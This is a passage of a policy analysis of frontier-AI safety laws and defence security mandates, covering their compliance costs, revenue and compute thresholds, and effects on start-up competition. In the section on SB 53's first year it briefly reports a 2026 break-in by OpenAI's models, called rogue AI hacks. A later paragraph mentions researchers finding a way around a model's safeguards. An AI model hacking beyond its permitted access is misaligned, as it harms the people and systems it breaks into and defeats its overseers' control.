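| $501 million | $4.4 million | −$5.6 million | $4.4 million |
| $525 million | $14.0 million | $4.0 million | $13.5 million |
| $600 million | $44.0 million | $34.0 million | $42.0 million |
| $1 billion | $204.0 million | $194.0 million | $194.0 million |

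With the notch, the developer has to reach $515 million in sales to match its profit at $490 million, and has to pass $525 million to exceed its profit at $500 million. With the phase-in, each dollar of sales above the line costs it 2 cents and leaves 38 cents of profit, so it always gains by growing.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that this kind of "regulatory cliff" might lead companies to stay just under 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. A developer cannot avoid the revenue threshold just by moving half of its sales into a subsidiary, because the laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control. Staying below the compute threshold is easier, but the company would have to limit later improvements to the model as well as the original training.

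In practice, the revenue notch probably deters very few developers. Growth would reduce profit only if it left revenue between $500 million and $525 million, and a company with $490 million in revenue would pass that range in a single year if it grew by more than about 7 percent. A serious challenger to the leading laboratories is likely to be growing much faster than that. The $10 million figure is also somewhat high for laws that mostly require documents. At $1 million a year, the range would end at $502.5 million.

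A duty to publish a framework is hard to phase in because a developer has to publish the whole document. Legislators could instead phase in the number of duties, for example by requiring the framework at $500 million, an audit every three years at $750 million and a yearly audit at $1 billion. They could also give developers more time. Illinois gives a newly covered developer 90 days before the audit duty begins, and basing coverage on the previous year's revenue gives developers some warning of all the duties. A longer delay would help a growing company but would also leave its security commitments unpublished while its models were becoming more valuable to steal. Delaying a standard that requires actual security measures, such as SL3, would help the company more, since such a standard might cost far more than a disclosure rule, but would also do more harm to security.

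### The first year of SB 53

Only California's law has been in force long enough to produce any evidence, and its first year has produced little evidence about competition. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, published in August 2026, estimates that only a few companies and models may currently meet the thresholds. That fits Epoch AI's figures from 2025, in which very few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Mistral Large 4, which the EU's Act probably covers, is probably below the thresholds in all three states.

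In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues of how to put SB 53 into practice. They describe the law as trusting frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They treat some basic matters as still for California to decide, including which companies the policy should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail will determine how much anyone learns about weight security.

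The leading companies had published frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law's additional cost to them is likely to be mostly paperwork and legal review. California's legislators did find, however, that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. No figures seem to have been published on what SB 53 has cost developers or whether it has kept any out of the market.

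The law is unlikely to have kept any company out of the market, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model can meet the main requirement with a page on its website. Testing the law's effect on entry would require a company near the revenue threshold that changed its plans because of it, and no such case has come to light.

Events that year revealed more about the law's limits as a safety measure. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models that summer, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The exemption for small companies did not cause this gap, since OpenAI is far above both thresholds. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, complains that developers' risk reports underestimate threats and omit important information,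 and notes that California still sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

These failures may lead to more expensive rules. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. If California required outside auditors to test security, the fixed cost of compliance would rise, and the exact revenue threshold would matter more.

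### What start-ups complain about

Start-ups complained about state AI rules in 2026, but mostly about other laws. In January, a commentary in Fortune argued that conflicting state laws were protecting incumbents from competition, and called for national rules to replace them. In June, Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* reported on a discussion among founders and their advocates, sponsored by the American Innovators Network, which campaigns for start-ups. These two articles, along with a complaint a16z made in September 2025, shortly before SB 53 became law, are a fair sample of the complaints.

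| Complaint | Source | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| No company can comply with every privacy law that applies to it | Axios | Privacy |
| Fifty sets of state standards are confusing and dangerous | Axios | State AI laws in general |
| Large companies may get access to new frontier models first | Axios | Access to models |
| Regulation is becoming a way to widen barriers to entry | Axios | Regulation in general |
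| California, Colorado and New York City each have different rules for hiring software | Fortune | Employment |
| California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year | Fortune | Consumer protection |
| PerceptIn's compliance costs far exceeded the $10,000 it had budgeted | Fortune | Self-driving vehicles |
| Bills in California and New York require complex, costly administration | a16z | State AI bills, possibly including SB 53 and RAISE |

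None of the eight complaints mentions model weights. The cybersecurity complaint comes closest, but it concerns ordinary small businesses, and its $16,000 figure is about one six-hundredth of the estimated cost of the smallest SL3 team. The complaint about hiring software is the most convincing, because a three-person company that sells such a tool must satisfy several regulatory regimes, and no revenue threshold seems to exempt it. PerceptIn has since gone out of business, but the commentary does not show that compliance costs were the reason.

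Eight complaints from three sources are not a representative sample, and most of the people making them build products on other companies' models, so they have no frontier weights to protect. Among start-ups, a strict weight-security rule would hurt only those hoping to train frontier models themselves. There are few of them, and a founder who had already given up on training such a model would be unlikely to attend a discussion about AI regulation.

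The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is also weaker for frontier security than for privacy or hiring. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers of advanced models operate nationwide. One framework could satisfy all three states if it met New York's requirements for detail. A large developer would still have to file separate ownership statements in New York and Illinois, publish some summaries in a machine-readable format for Illinois, and report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

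## Federal proposals in the United States in 2026

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by the start of December 2026, but it had two detailed proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. Anthropic published the other proposal in June and later turned it into a draft bill. Anthropic's proposal fits the critics' idea of a moat better than any of the laws discussed so far, because an incumbent wrote a security rule that its competitors would have to follow.

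### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) recommends that governments require large developers to maintain a security programme. The programme would cover model weights, the systems that train and run models, partners' access, and the company's internal development processes. It would have to withstand attacks by outsiders and insiders, with stronger protection where a theft would do more damage. Developers would describe the programme publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. They would have to attack their own defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them.

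This goes further than the state laws, which let a developer promise as little security as it chooses. The agency would still have to decide how much security is enough. Anthropic mentions "sophisticated state actors" when it explains the danger but not in the duty it recommends, so the agency could require something like SL3 or SL4. Developers would also have to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if the theft had harmed nobody, which California's law does not clearly require.

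These duties would apply only to developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's, but the financial condition exempts nearly all the small companies that the EU's threshold covers.

The spending test also fixes a weakness in the state laws, which exempt a laboratory with no sales from their main duties no matter how much money it has raised. But whether the test covers a laboratory depends on how quickly it spends. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on research over 18 months would exceed the limit, while one that spread the same sum over three years would spend $667 million a year and stay exempt.

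Accounting could also put companies that rent computing at a disadvantage. A developer that bought a $1.5 billion computing cluster might record the cost over five years, at $300 million a year, while a start-up that rented its computing would record each payment in full when it was made. Legislators would have to define research spending in a way that did not penalise renting, which is often a new company's only option.

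### What changed in the October draft

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that on 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the June ideas into legislative language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's statement at length and disputes most of it.

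| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A programme against outside and inside threats | "A robust security program", in a spokesperson's words |
| Evaluators | Independent of the developer, possibly licensed | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Several options, from court action to direct orders by an agency | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
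| State laws | Congress may override them only with a very strong federal regime | Overrides those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | An agency reviews coverage every year and may write detailed rules | The Commerce Department can never set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

The security duty in the June framework seems to have carried over into the draft bill. The spokesperson's phrase in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) matches the wording of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a short summary of the framework. Hashim (2026) criticizes the draft in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* but lists its security provisions among its improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

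Most of the other changes would make compliance cheaper. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that if auditors didn't need licenses, they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. That would be bad for safety, but it would also reduce a fixed cost that burdens small developers most. An incumbent that wanted to exclude competitors would have done better to push for a few expensive, licensed auditors.

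The fixed text could help or hurt entrants. Regulators could not gradually raise the requirements for evaluators, so a new company would be somewhat less uncertain about which rules will apply to it in two years. But if the draft also dropped the annual review of who is covered, only Congress could raise the compute threshold as training got cheaper.

### The FRONTIER Act and its auditors

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June as the Great American AI Act. The draft set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times Anthropic's, and divided the developers above it into two groups by revenue. Those with more than $500 million a year would have to publish a safety framework, and licensed auditors would examine them twice a year. Those with between $50 million and $500 million would have to publish a report with each release and report serious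 incidents within 15 days. The draft also protected whistleblowers throughout the industry.

Like the state laws, the discussion draft let developers choose their own safety practices. But auditors would judge both whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. A company that promised only SL2 for a model worth stealing could therefore fail its audit, which could not happen under California's law.

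How much the FRONTIER Act would add to the cost of weight security depends largely on the auditors. Under the discussion draft, a developer's precautions would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. Auditors would have difficulty using that test to choose between SL3 and SL4. They might instead compare a developer with their other clients, in which case the richest laboratories would set the standard for every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 1047 could have had the same effect through the courts.

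The two proposals would also punish violations differently. The discussion draft allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. At that rate, two months of fines for one violation could equal a year's revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $60 million, while a full year of fines would cost a laboratory with $50 billion about 0.7 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with worldwide revenue, which is fairer to small companies, but a laboratory with no sales would pay nothing unless the law set a minimum fine.

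### Four developers under the two proposals

The table below shows how both proposals would treat four hypothetical developers, assuming the FRONTIER Act keeps the thresholds in its discussion draft. The leading laboratory has 5,000 employees and $50 billion in revenue. The first start-up has fewer than 480 employees and no revenue, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The second start-up has trained one model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, spends $100 million a year and has little revenue. The university group has $5 million a year to spend. The costs are the earlier estimates for security teams, shown as a share of revenue for the laboratory and of spending for the others.

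| Developer | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | SL3 team | SL4 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Covered | Covered | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Start-up spending $1.2 billion | Covered | Exempt | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Start-up spending $100 million | Exempt | Exempt | 9.6% | 40% |
| University group | Exempt | Exempt | 192% | 800% |

The exemptions cover the two developers that could least afford the security. They differ only on the start-up that spends $1.2 billion, which is a realistic case. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory led by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised more than $3 billion by mid-2026 without any revenue. Anthropic's answer to this case is better on safety grounds.

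An SL3 requirement would be unlikely to stop such a start-up. An investor who expected to get back $1.03 for every dollar would instead expect about $1.02 with the SL3 team and just under $1.00 with the SL4 team. These figures leave out the costs of evaluators and reports, as well as the items missing from the earlier estimates.

The university group is exempt as a developer but might have duties when it has access to another developer's model. Anthropic wants anyone with privileged access to a covered model to protect it if the access could be misused. Researchers who study a version of a model with its safeguards removed would need security suited to that risk. They could avoid most of the cost by working on the developer's machines, but the developer would then control their access.

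The same duty applies to independent evaluators, many of which are much smaller than the companies they examine. If the duty were strict enough to require an SL3 team, only a few evaluators could afford one, and they could charge more for evaluations. A security rule might then indirectly raise an entrant's costs.

### Provos on overhead that becomes a moat

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) makes the most developed argument against Anthropic's framework on competition grounds. Niels Provos, a security researcher who builds open-source tools for AI agents, wrote it in July, before the draft bill leaked. He argues that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and government relations, while a cheaper competitor can avoid that spending. If the law makes these a condition of deploying a model, Anthropic's costs hardly change, but a competitor has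 to pay for them too.

Provos accepts that the thresholds spare small laboratories, but thinks the barrier matters most where the rules begin to apply, as a start-up becomes a credible threat to the incumbents. The $1 billion spending test can bring a start-up under the rules before it has made a sale. Approved evaluators, law firms and compliance vendors would also gain, and customers would pay more if cheaper alternatives arrived late or not at all.

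The table supports the point about coverage, since the first start-up has to comply while it is still losing money. It also shows where the argument is weak, because the security team would add very little to that start-up's existing spending. Like any fixed cost, the team's cost gives the incumbent a price advantage only if a competitor gives up.

Delay would be a more serious threat, as it is under any approval regime. For a start-up that spends $1.2 billion a year, waiting one month to release its only model would cost $100 million, more than employing the smallest SL3 team for ten years. Anthropic concedes that a mature market of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and the established laboratories might book the few good evaluators first.

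Provos's phrase "a permissioned market" makes such delays sound more certain than they are under the framework. A developer would have to publish its test results when it released a model and regularly admit an evaluator, but it would not need a permit for each release. Under the toughest option, an agency could ban further releases by a developer that had skipped an evaluation or whose deployed models posed too much risk. Anthropic also suggests safeguards, such as requiring the agency to go to court and to hold equally capable models to the same standards. The October draft moved further from a permit system by requiring the Commerce Department to prove an imminent danger in court.

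Provos never mentions the framework's security duties, so the argument shows little about weight security. Provos also recommends controls that would help protect weights, including login keys built into hardware and a default ban on outgoing network connections. In Provos's analysis of 70 breaches, three such controls together could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65 percent. Provos objects to making safety evaluations a condition of releasing a model, and a legislator could accept that objection and still require developers to guard their weights.

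The argument also relies on competition from open-weight models. The Chinese company Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $4.40 per million output tokens for its GLM 5.2 model, while Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $2.28 with GLM 5.2 and $20 with Claude Fable 5. Provos concludes that a rule that burdens cheap substitutes would protect Anthropic's profit margins.

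But Provos also says that the financial thresholds may exempt GLM, and that foreign open-weight models would stay available to anyone willing to ignore American law. If so, the framework would impose costs on Anthropic but not on one of its cheapest competitors, which would be an odd result if it were meant to protect Anthropic from competition. Provos replies that the exemption may not last. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train, and applying one to foreign open-weight models would mean restricting who could host or sell them in the United States. That would seriously restrict competition, but Anthropic did not propose it in June.

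### Sacks and the compute threshold

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that Anthropic's proposal would cover too many companies. The day after the draft leaked, he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The proposed threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the leading models take about 100 times that to train. On 30 November, Sacks argued that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

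Sacks is right about the computing threshold, for the reason Engine gave in California. If prices fell by 30 percent a year from the level used for SB 1047, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $1.2 million after six years, and a law with that threshold as its only condition would apply to many ordinary start-ups.

However, the June framework also exempts a start-up that trains a model well above 10^25 FLOP until it earns $500 million a year from AI or spends $1 billion a year on research. Cheaper computing does not lower either figure. If the October draft kept this exemption, Sacks's claim is wrong for nearly all start-ups and independent developers. If Anthropic dropped it when turning the framework into a bill, Sacks is right, and the start-up in the table that spends $100 million would have to spend nearly a tenth of its budget on an SL3 team alone.

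A narrower version of the claim is true even with the financial condition. Neither test requires the money to be connected to the model that crosses the compute threshold. In 2032, a software company might earn $600 million a year from AI features, mostly built on other companies' models, and train one small model of its own for $1.2 million. It would meet both conditions, although its model would be far behind the frontier.

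The company could easily afford a $9.6 million security team, but the team would cost eight times as much as training the model. The company might sensibly drop the model and buy everything from Anthropic or OpenAI. The rule would then have removed a small competitor to the large developers without driving anyone out of business. That outcome depends on how strictly the agency applied the rule, because Anthropic wants security to match the damage a theft would do, and few people would bother to steal a weak model.

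The yearly review of the criteria could prevent this by raising the compute threshold as the frontier moved, but it could also make the problem worse by introducing a capability threshold. Anthropic essentially describes this possible threshold as an alternative to one "based simply on training costs", and it is unclear whether the financial condition would survive the change. Small companies would remain exempt if a capability test replaced only the compute threshold, but if it also replaced the financial condition, it would cover any start-up with a dangerous enough model, however little money it had.

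### Critics who found the draft too weak

Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the October draft as too weak. Hashim argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reads as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer and its users but, as Calvin pointed out, not the harm of leaving the model available.

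Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than it fears the government's inability to enforce rules against everyone. This is a different kind of self-interest from the one Provos and Sacks have in mind. A company that wants rules to protect it from competitors needs them to be expensive for others to follow, and these critics complain that Anthropic's would be too cheap to follow and too hard to enforce. Overriding stronger state laws would benefit all the large developers but do little to keep new ones out.

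The security provisions are an exception to this criticism, because Hashim praised them. An incumbent's advantage is also easiest to see in this part of the draft, since Anthropic already has a security programme. People who distrust Anthropic's motives still considered this part of its bill an improvement.

Cimino's reply dealt with the safety advocates' complaints. Cimino wrote that Anthropic would revise the language on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Cimino defended a meaningful burden of proof for blocking a model, arguing that the government could abuse that power, and said the draft had taken its definition of catastrophic risk from California law. None of the four criticisms Cimino addressed concerned the cost to start-ups. Anthropic's answer to that complaint is that the June framework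 should apply only to developers above the financial thresholds.

Anthropic's position has since changed again. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Weight security is not one of the five. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

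These principles could affect competition more than the security duty would, and less predictably. Embedded evaluators would be awkward for a small company, which would have to give outsiders the same access as employees while limiting the number of people with access to its weights. A speed limit on the leaders might give a follower time to catch up, but if it applied equally to the follower, it could preserve the incumbents' lead.

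### Executive Order 14409 and advance information

Executive Order 14409 could favour large developers without imposing any costs. It provides for a voluntary framework under which the government reviews AI models, so the four questions about coverage and cost do not apply. Officials previewed the order's text to selected companies before it was published, and any advantage comes from knowing the contents early and having access to decision-makers.

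Suppose the framework recommended secure hardware that takes nine months to obtain, and a bank or government department preferred models that had passed review. A company that saw the text four months early could order the hardware immediately, while a start-up would have to wait for publication. Both would pay the same price, but the start-up would lose four months of sales to those customers. The delay would therefore be an entry barrier even by Stigler's definition.

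Publishing the text would end the head start, but its effects might remain. The companies that saw the preview could have commented before the wording was final, and might have steered it towards measures they already used. Officials could prevent this with little effort by releasing drafts to everyone at the same time and publishing the comments they received.

Large companies with contacts in Washington can still be treated unfavourably. Provos recounts that export controls briefly forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks a formal power to block models, subject to quick challenge in court, would be better than such improvised decisions. This formal power would probably help entrants most, because companies without lobbyists have a greater need for a published procedure.

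Anthropic's framework would create a smaller information advantage for covered developers. It calls for channels through which they could tell the agency and one another about distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission, and share methods of detecting and preventing them. A start-up below the thresholds would avoid the security duties but would miss these warnings unless the agency let exempt developers join voluntarily.

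## Security rules for US defence contractors

Weight-security laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition, but American defence contractors have had a similar duty since the end of 2017. Companies of any size that handle sensitive military information for the US Department of Defense must protect it from theft. The department has published estimates of the cost of part of this work for small and large firms. Among security mandates with such official estimates, this is probably the closest to a weight-security law, although the information consists largely of documents and technical data, which are easier to isolate than model weights that researchers use all day.

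### From promises to inspections

The Defense Department's purchasing rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), includes a contract clause, 252.204-7012, that requires contractors to protect "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Contractors had until 31 December 2017 to implement the 110 requirements in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's SP 800-171, which include multifactor login, fixing known software flaws and tracking security incidents. Contractors must pass the duty on to every subcontractor that receives the information, and any cloud service they use for it must meet FedRAMP, the government's cloud security standard, or an equivalent. Less sensitive contract information needs only 15 basic measures.

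For several years, the Department of Defense mostly took contractors' word that they complied. In 2019 it announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme to check their compliance. After the first version drew about 750 public comments, officials cut the number of levels from five to three, according to the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The requirement counts in the table come from *DoD Issues Final Rule Establishing CMMC Program*, a guide by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

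| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or a private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same, in a small number of high-priority programmes | 134 | The government, every three years, after a private assessor has certified Level 2 |

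The programme began on 16 December 2024, but the department could not routinely write the levels into contracts until a second rule (Department of Defense, 2025) took effect on 10 November 2025. The requirements phase in over three years, a pace the department says it chose partly to limit the cost to small companies (Friedman, 2025, *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*).

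A company must reach the required level before it can win the contract, so a shortage of assessors could itself be a barrier. In the second year of its cost model, the department expected private assessors to certify 673 larger companies and 1,926 small ones. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials can issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. A company that already has defence contracts can book an assessor early, while a newcomer may have to wait before it can earn anything from defence work.

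### What certification costs small and large firms

The Department of Defense (2024) estimated costs separately for small businesses and for all larger ones. The table below averages each estimate over the first three years and compares it with the revenue of two illustrative contractors, one with $5 million a year and one with $500 million.

| Requirement | Small firm, per year | Share of $5 million | Larger firm, per year | Share of $500 million |
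|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $5,977 | 0.12% | $4,042 | 0.0008% |
| Level 2, self-assessed | $12,399 | 0.25% | $16,276 | 0.003% |
| Level 2, private assessor | $34,890 | 0.70% | $39,256 | 0.008% |
| Level 3, including Level 2 certification | $1.43 million | 29% | $11.2 million | 2.2% |

Assessment is almost entirely a fixed cost. A Level 2 certification costs the larger firm only about 10 percent more than it costs the small one. At Level 1 the small firm pays more than the larger one, because the department assumes the small firm hires an outside specialist at $260 an hour for work that a larger firm gives to its own staff at less than $100 an hour.

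The Level 2 cost is still modest for a company that works mainly in defence. The small contractor in the table could recover it by raising its prices 0.7 percent. But if only a tenth of its sales were to the military, it would have to recover $34,890 from $500,000 in defence sales, which would take a 7 percent increase, and it might reasonably give up its defence work. A larger contractor with $50 million in defence sales would need an increase of less than 0.1 percent.

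Level 3 is the most similar to security for model weights, because it aims to stop "advanced persistent threats", which the department defines in nearly the same words as SB 1047 did. The department estimates that the additional measures would cost a small firm $2.7 million to set up and $490,000 a year to maintain, compared with $21.1 million and $4.12 million for a larger one. The larger firm pays more in this example, but the small firm pays a larger share of its revenue. Its share is 89 times the larger firm's for a Level 2 certification and 13 times at Level 3. Without the set-up costs, the Level 3 shares fall to about 11 percent for the small firm and 0.8 percent for the larger one.

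A company with $5 million in revenue would have to charge far more to cover such costs, but few companies will face them. The department expected just 50 companies, 45 of them small, to seek Level 3 certification in the second year of its model.

The small firm's $1.43 million a year is about a seventh of the $9.6 million estimated earlier for the smallest SL3 team. The two figures measure different things. Level 3 adds only 24 requirements to the 110 in Level 2, and the department's engineering figures are expert estimates, not records of actual spending. Still, the gap suggests the staffing estimate may be too high for a developer that can keep its weights in one small, isolated system.

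### The costs that the department left out

The Level 1 and Level 2 figures cover only the cost of proving that the required measures are in place, not the cost of buying, installing and maintaining them. The department reasoned that its contracts already required the measures, so contractors should have paid for them by the end of 2017. It also assumed that every company would pass its assessment on the first attempt.

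The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) gives good reason to doubt that contractors had already paid. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but 17 were unsuitable, for example because they kept no protected information on their own networks. The auditors assessed the other nine, plus one from an earlier audit, and found that contractors had not consistently implemented the required controls. The problems included weak passwords, missing multifactor login and known software flaws left unfixed. The department's contracting offices had not checked whether contractors were complying, and did not always know which contracts involved protected information.

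The auditors examined only nine companies and did not choose them at random, so their results cannot be used to estimate how common these failures were among thousands of contractors. But another audit by the inspector general, reported by Inside Defense, found similar failures at contractors that do military research. Universities in that group are subject to the same controls.

The estimated cost of CMMC therefore depends heavily on the baseline, the situation the analyst compares the rule with. Suppose implementing all 110 requirements costs a small contractor $300,000 over three years (an invented figure), and it earns $15 million in that time.

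| Requirements already in place | Cost of reaching certified Level 2 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All | $104,670 | 0.7% |
| Half | $254,670 | 1.7% |
| None | $404,670 | 2.7% |

The department's estimate covers the first row. This is a defensible way to judge CMMC as a new rule, because a contractor in the second row had promised to do the work and was saving money that its more honest competitors were spending. Inspections remove that unfair advantage, and some of the competitors that benefit will be small firms.

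The third row is more relevant to barriers to entry. A company that has never worked for the military has signed no such contract and has to pay for both the security measures and proof of compliance. The department's count of affected companies does not account for new entrants. If a government imposes a duty in one rule and inspects compliance under another, a cost estimate for the second rule alone can understate the cost of the whole regime.

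The same problem applies to AI, but it could help or hurt incumbents. The earlier conclusion that an SL3 law would add little to the leading laboratories' spending assumes that they already do roughly what SL3 requires. Outsiders' evidence for this comes mainly from the laboratories' own descriptions and specialists' impressions. If inspectors found gaps like those at the defence contractors, the law would cost incumbents more than expected, and their advantage over entrants would be smaller.

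### Whether small firms left defence work

Many small companies have stopped winning defence contracts. In testimony to a House committee, Schwartz (2026) cites a GAO finding that the number of small businesses with defence awards fell by 43 percent between 2011 and 2020, even as the money going to small businesses rose by about 15 percent. The number fell by another 5 percent in 2021 and 7 percent in 2022.

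Security rules cannot explain most of this decline. It started years before the 2017 deadline, and between 2011 and 2020 the number of larger contractors fell slightly faster than the number of small ones. In 2021 and 2022 small firms left faster than larger ones. A growing burden from CMMC may have contributed, but the pandemic and inflation could have had the same effect.

The best evidence on why companies left is a survey by Hyatt and Everhart, in *The ‘shrinking’ defense industrial base*. They used public spending records to find companies that had apparently left after last holding a direct contract with the department between 2015 and 2021. According to the journal version of the study, they wrote to about 45,000 of these companies and got 1,037 replies, of which 679 confirmed the exit and gave a detailed reason.

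| Main reason | Companies |
|---|---|
| Stopped bidding because of something about working with the department | 165 |
| Still bidding, but had won nothing | 127 |
| The contract was only ever a one-off | 78 |
| The department stopped asking for the product or service | 78 |
| Now works only as a subcontractor | 59 |
| Other | 172 |

Hyatt and Everhart then asked companies what had put them off bidding, allowing more than one answer. Companies cited bureaucracy 81 times, the cumbersome bidding process 74 times and CMMC 18 times. The survey slides give CMMC's share as 6 percent of all answers, but their total omits the largest category, and the correct figure is 5 percent. Even if each mention came from a different company, fewer than 3 percent of the 679 companies blamed CMMC. Another 19 answers blamed DFARS rules in general, which could include the security clause.

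From these numbers, security rules appear to have been a minor cause of exit up to 2022, though the survey has serious limits. Only about 2 percent of the companies replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Companies that had closed were probably hard to reach. The 28 answers along the lines of "not worth it" may partly reflect security costs. The survey also left out companies that had only ever been subcontractors and those that considered defence work but never started, although this last group matters most for the question of entry.

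The greatest limitation is that these companies left before any contract required certification under the current programme, so they could react only to the clause, the first version of CMMC or the prospect of further requirements. A better test would compare companies that handle protected information with similar contractors that do not, before and after November 2025, but nobody seems to have published one yet.

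Hyatt and Everhart estimate that existing counts of companies leaving defence contracting are about 50 percent too high, because they include companies that merged, changed their registration or became subcontractors. A company that becomes a subcontractor must still follow the security rules if it continues to receive protected information.

### Keeping protected data in a small enclave

A small contractor can reduce its costs by limiting where it keeps the protected information. CMMC applies to the computer systems that process, store or transmit it, and a contractor can have its whole network assessed or just an enclave, a separate part of the network. It can also rent the enclave from a specialist.

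Suppose a company of 50 people makes machine parts, and six of them work with military drawings. The company gives those six accounts on a hosted system with its own email, file storage and virtual desktops, and bans the drawings from every other computer. If the host charges $300 per user per month (an invented price), the company pays $21,600 a year instead of $180,000 for all 50. The other 44 employees work as before. The assessment should also cost less, because the assessor has a much smaller system to examine and the department lists the system's size and complexity among the factors that affect the price.

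The host sets up many of the controls once and divides the cost among its customers, so the contractor pays a monthly fee per user instead of part of the fixed cost. The contractor still has to control who gets an account, train those people and monitor what they print. The final rule made outsourcing somewhat easier by reducing the burden on outside service providers, as the law firm Taft explains in *DoD Issues the Final Rule for the CMMC Program*.

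An enclave helps much less if most employees need the information, or if machines on the factory floor have to read the drawings. AI developers have the same problem, because most of the technical staff at a small laboratory may work with the weights, and the enclave has to contain a large computing cluster. An enclave could work better for a start-up whose product runs on another company's model, since the start-up can leave the weights with that company and protect only its customers' data. RAND's SL3 uses a similar idea when it puts the weights behind a restricted interface.

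### RAND's comparison of security regimes

In a RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compare the defence clause with American security regimes for classified contracts, chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They looked at who ran each regime, what it required, how compliance was checked and what happened to violators. Self-assessment worked poorly. When health officials began auditing a sample of organisations that had been assessing themselves, they found widespread violations, much as the defence auditors did.

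Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to both the risk a company poses and its capacity to comply. The chemical rules, for example, let each plant write its own plan for meeting 18 security goals. A university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building can put better locks on that building instead of fencing the whole campus, as a rigid rule might require.

Flexible rules can still be harder on small organisations, as the health care providers mentioned earlier found. One security manager told the RAND team that the detailed rules for classified work were easier to understand and follow, although other interviewees found them too rigid. The finding is based on interviews and government reviews, because nobody measured and compared the costs of the two approaches.

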